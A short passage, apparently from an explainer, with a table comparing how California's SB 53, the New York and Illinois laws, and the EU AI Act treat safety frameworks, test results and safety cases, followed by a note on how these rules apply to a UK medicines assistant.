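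| Law | Published framework? | Test results? | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only a summary of risk assessments | No |
| The New York and Illinois laws | Yes, broadly on California's model | Less central than the framework | Not the basis of the Californian model |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Only under the voluntary code | Yes, in documents for the regulator | No, but the code requires a written justification |
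| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, in the technical documentation | No |

The medicines assistant serves people in the UK, so the EU rules don't apply unless its operator starts selling it in the EU. British medical device rules may already apply. SB 53 might cover the company that supplies the model, but only for catastrophic risks. The operator may therefore have no legal duty to write the kind of case described here, though its medical director can still refuse to sign without one.
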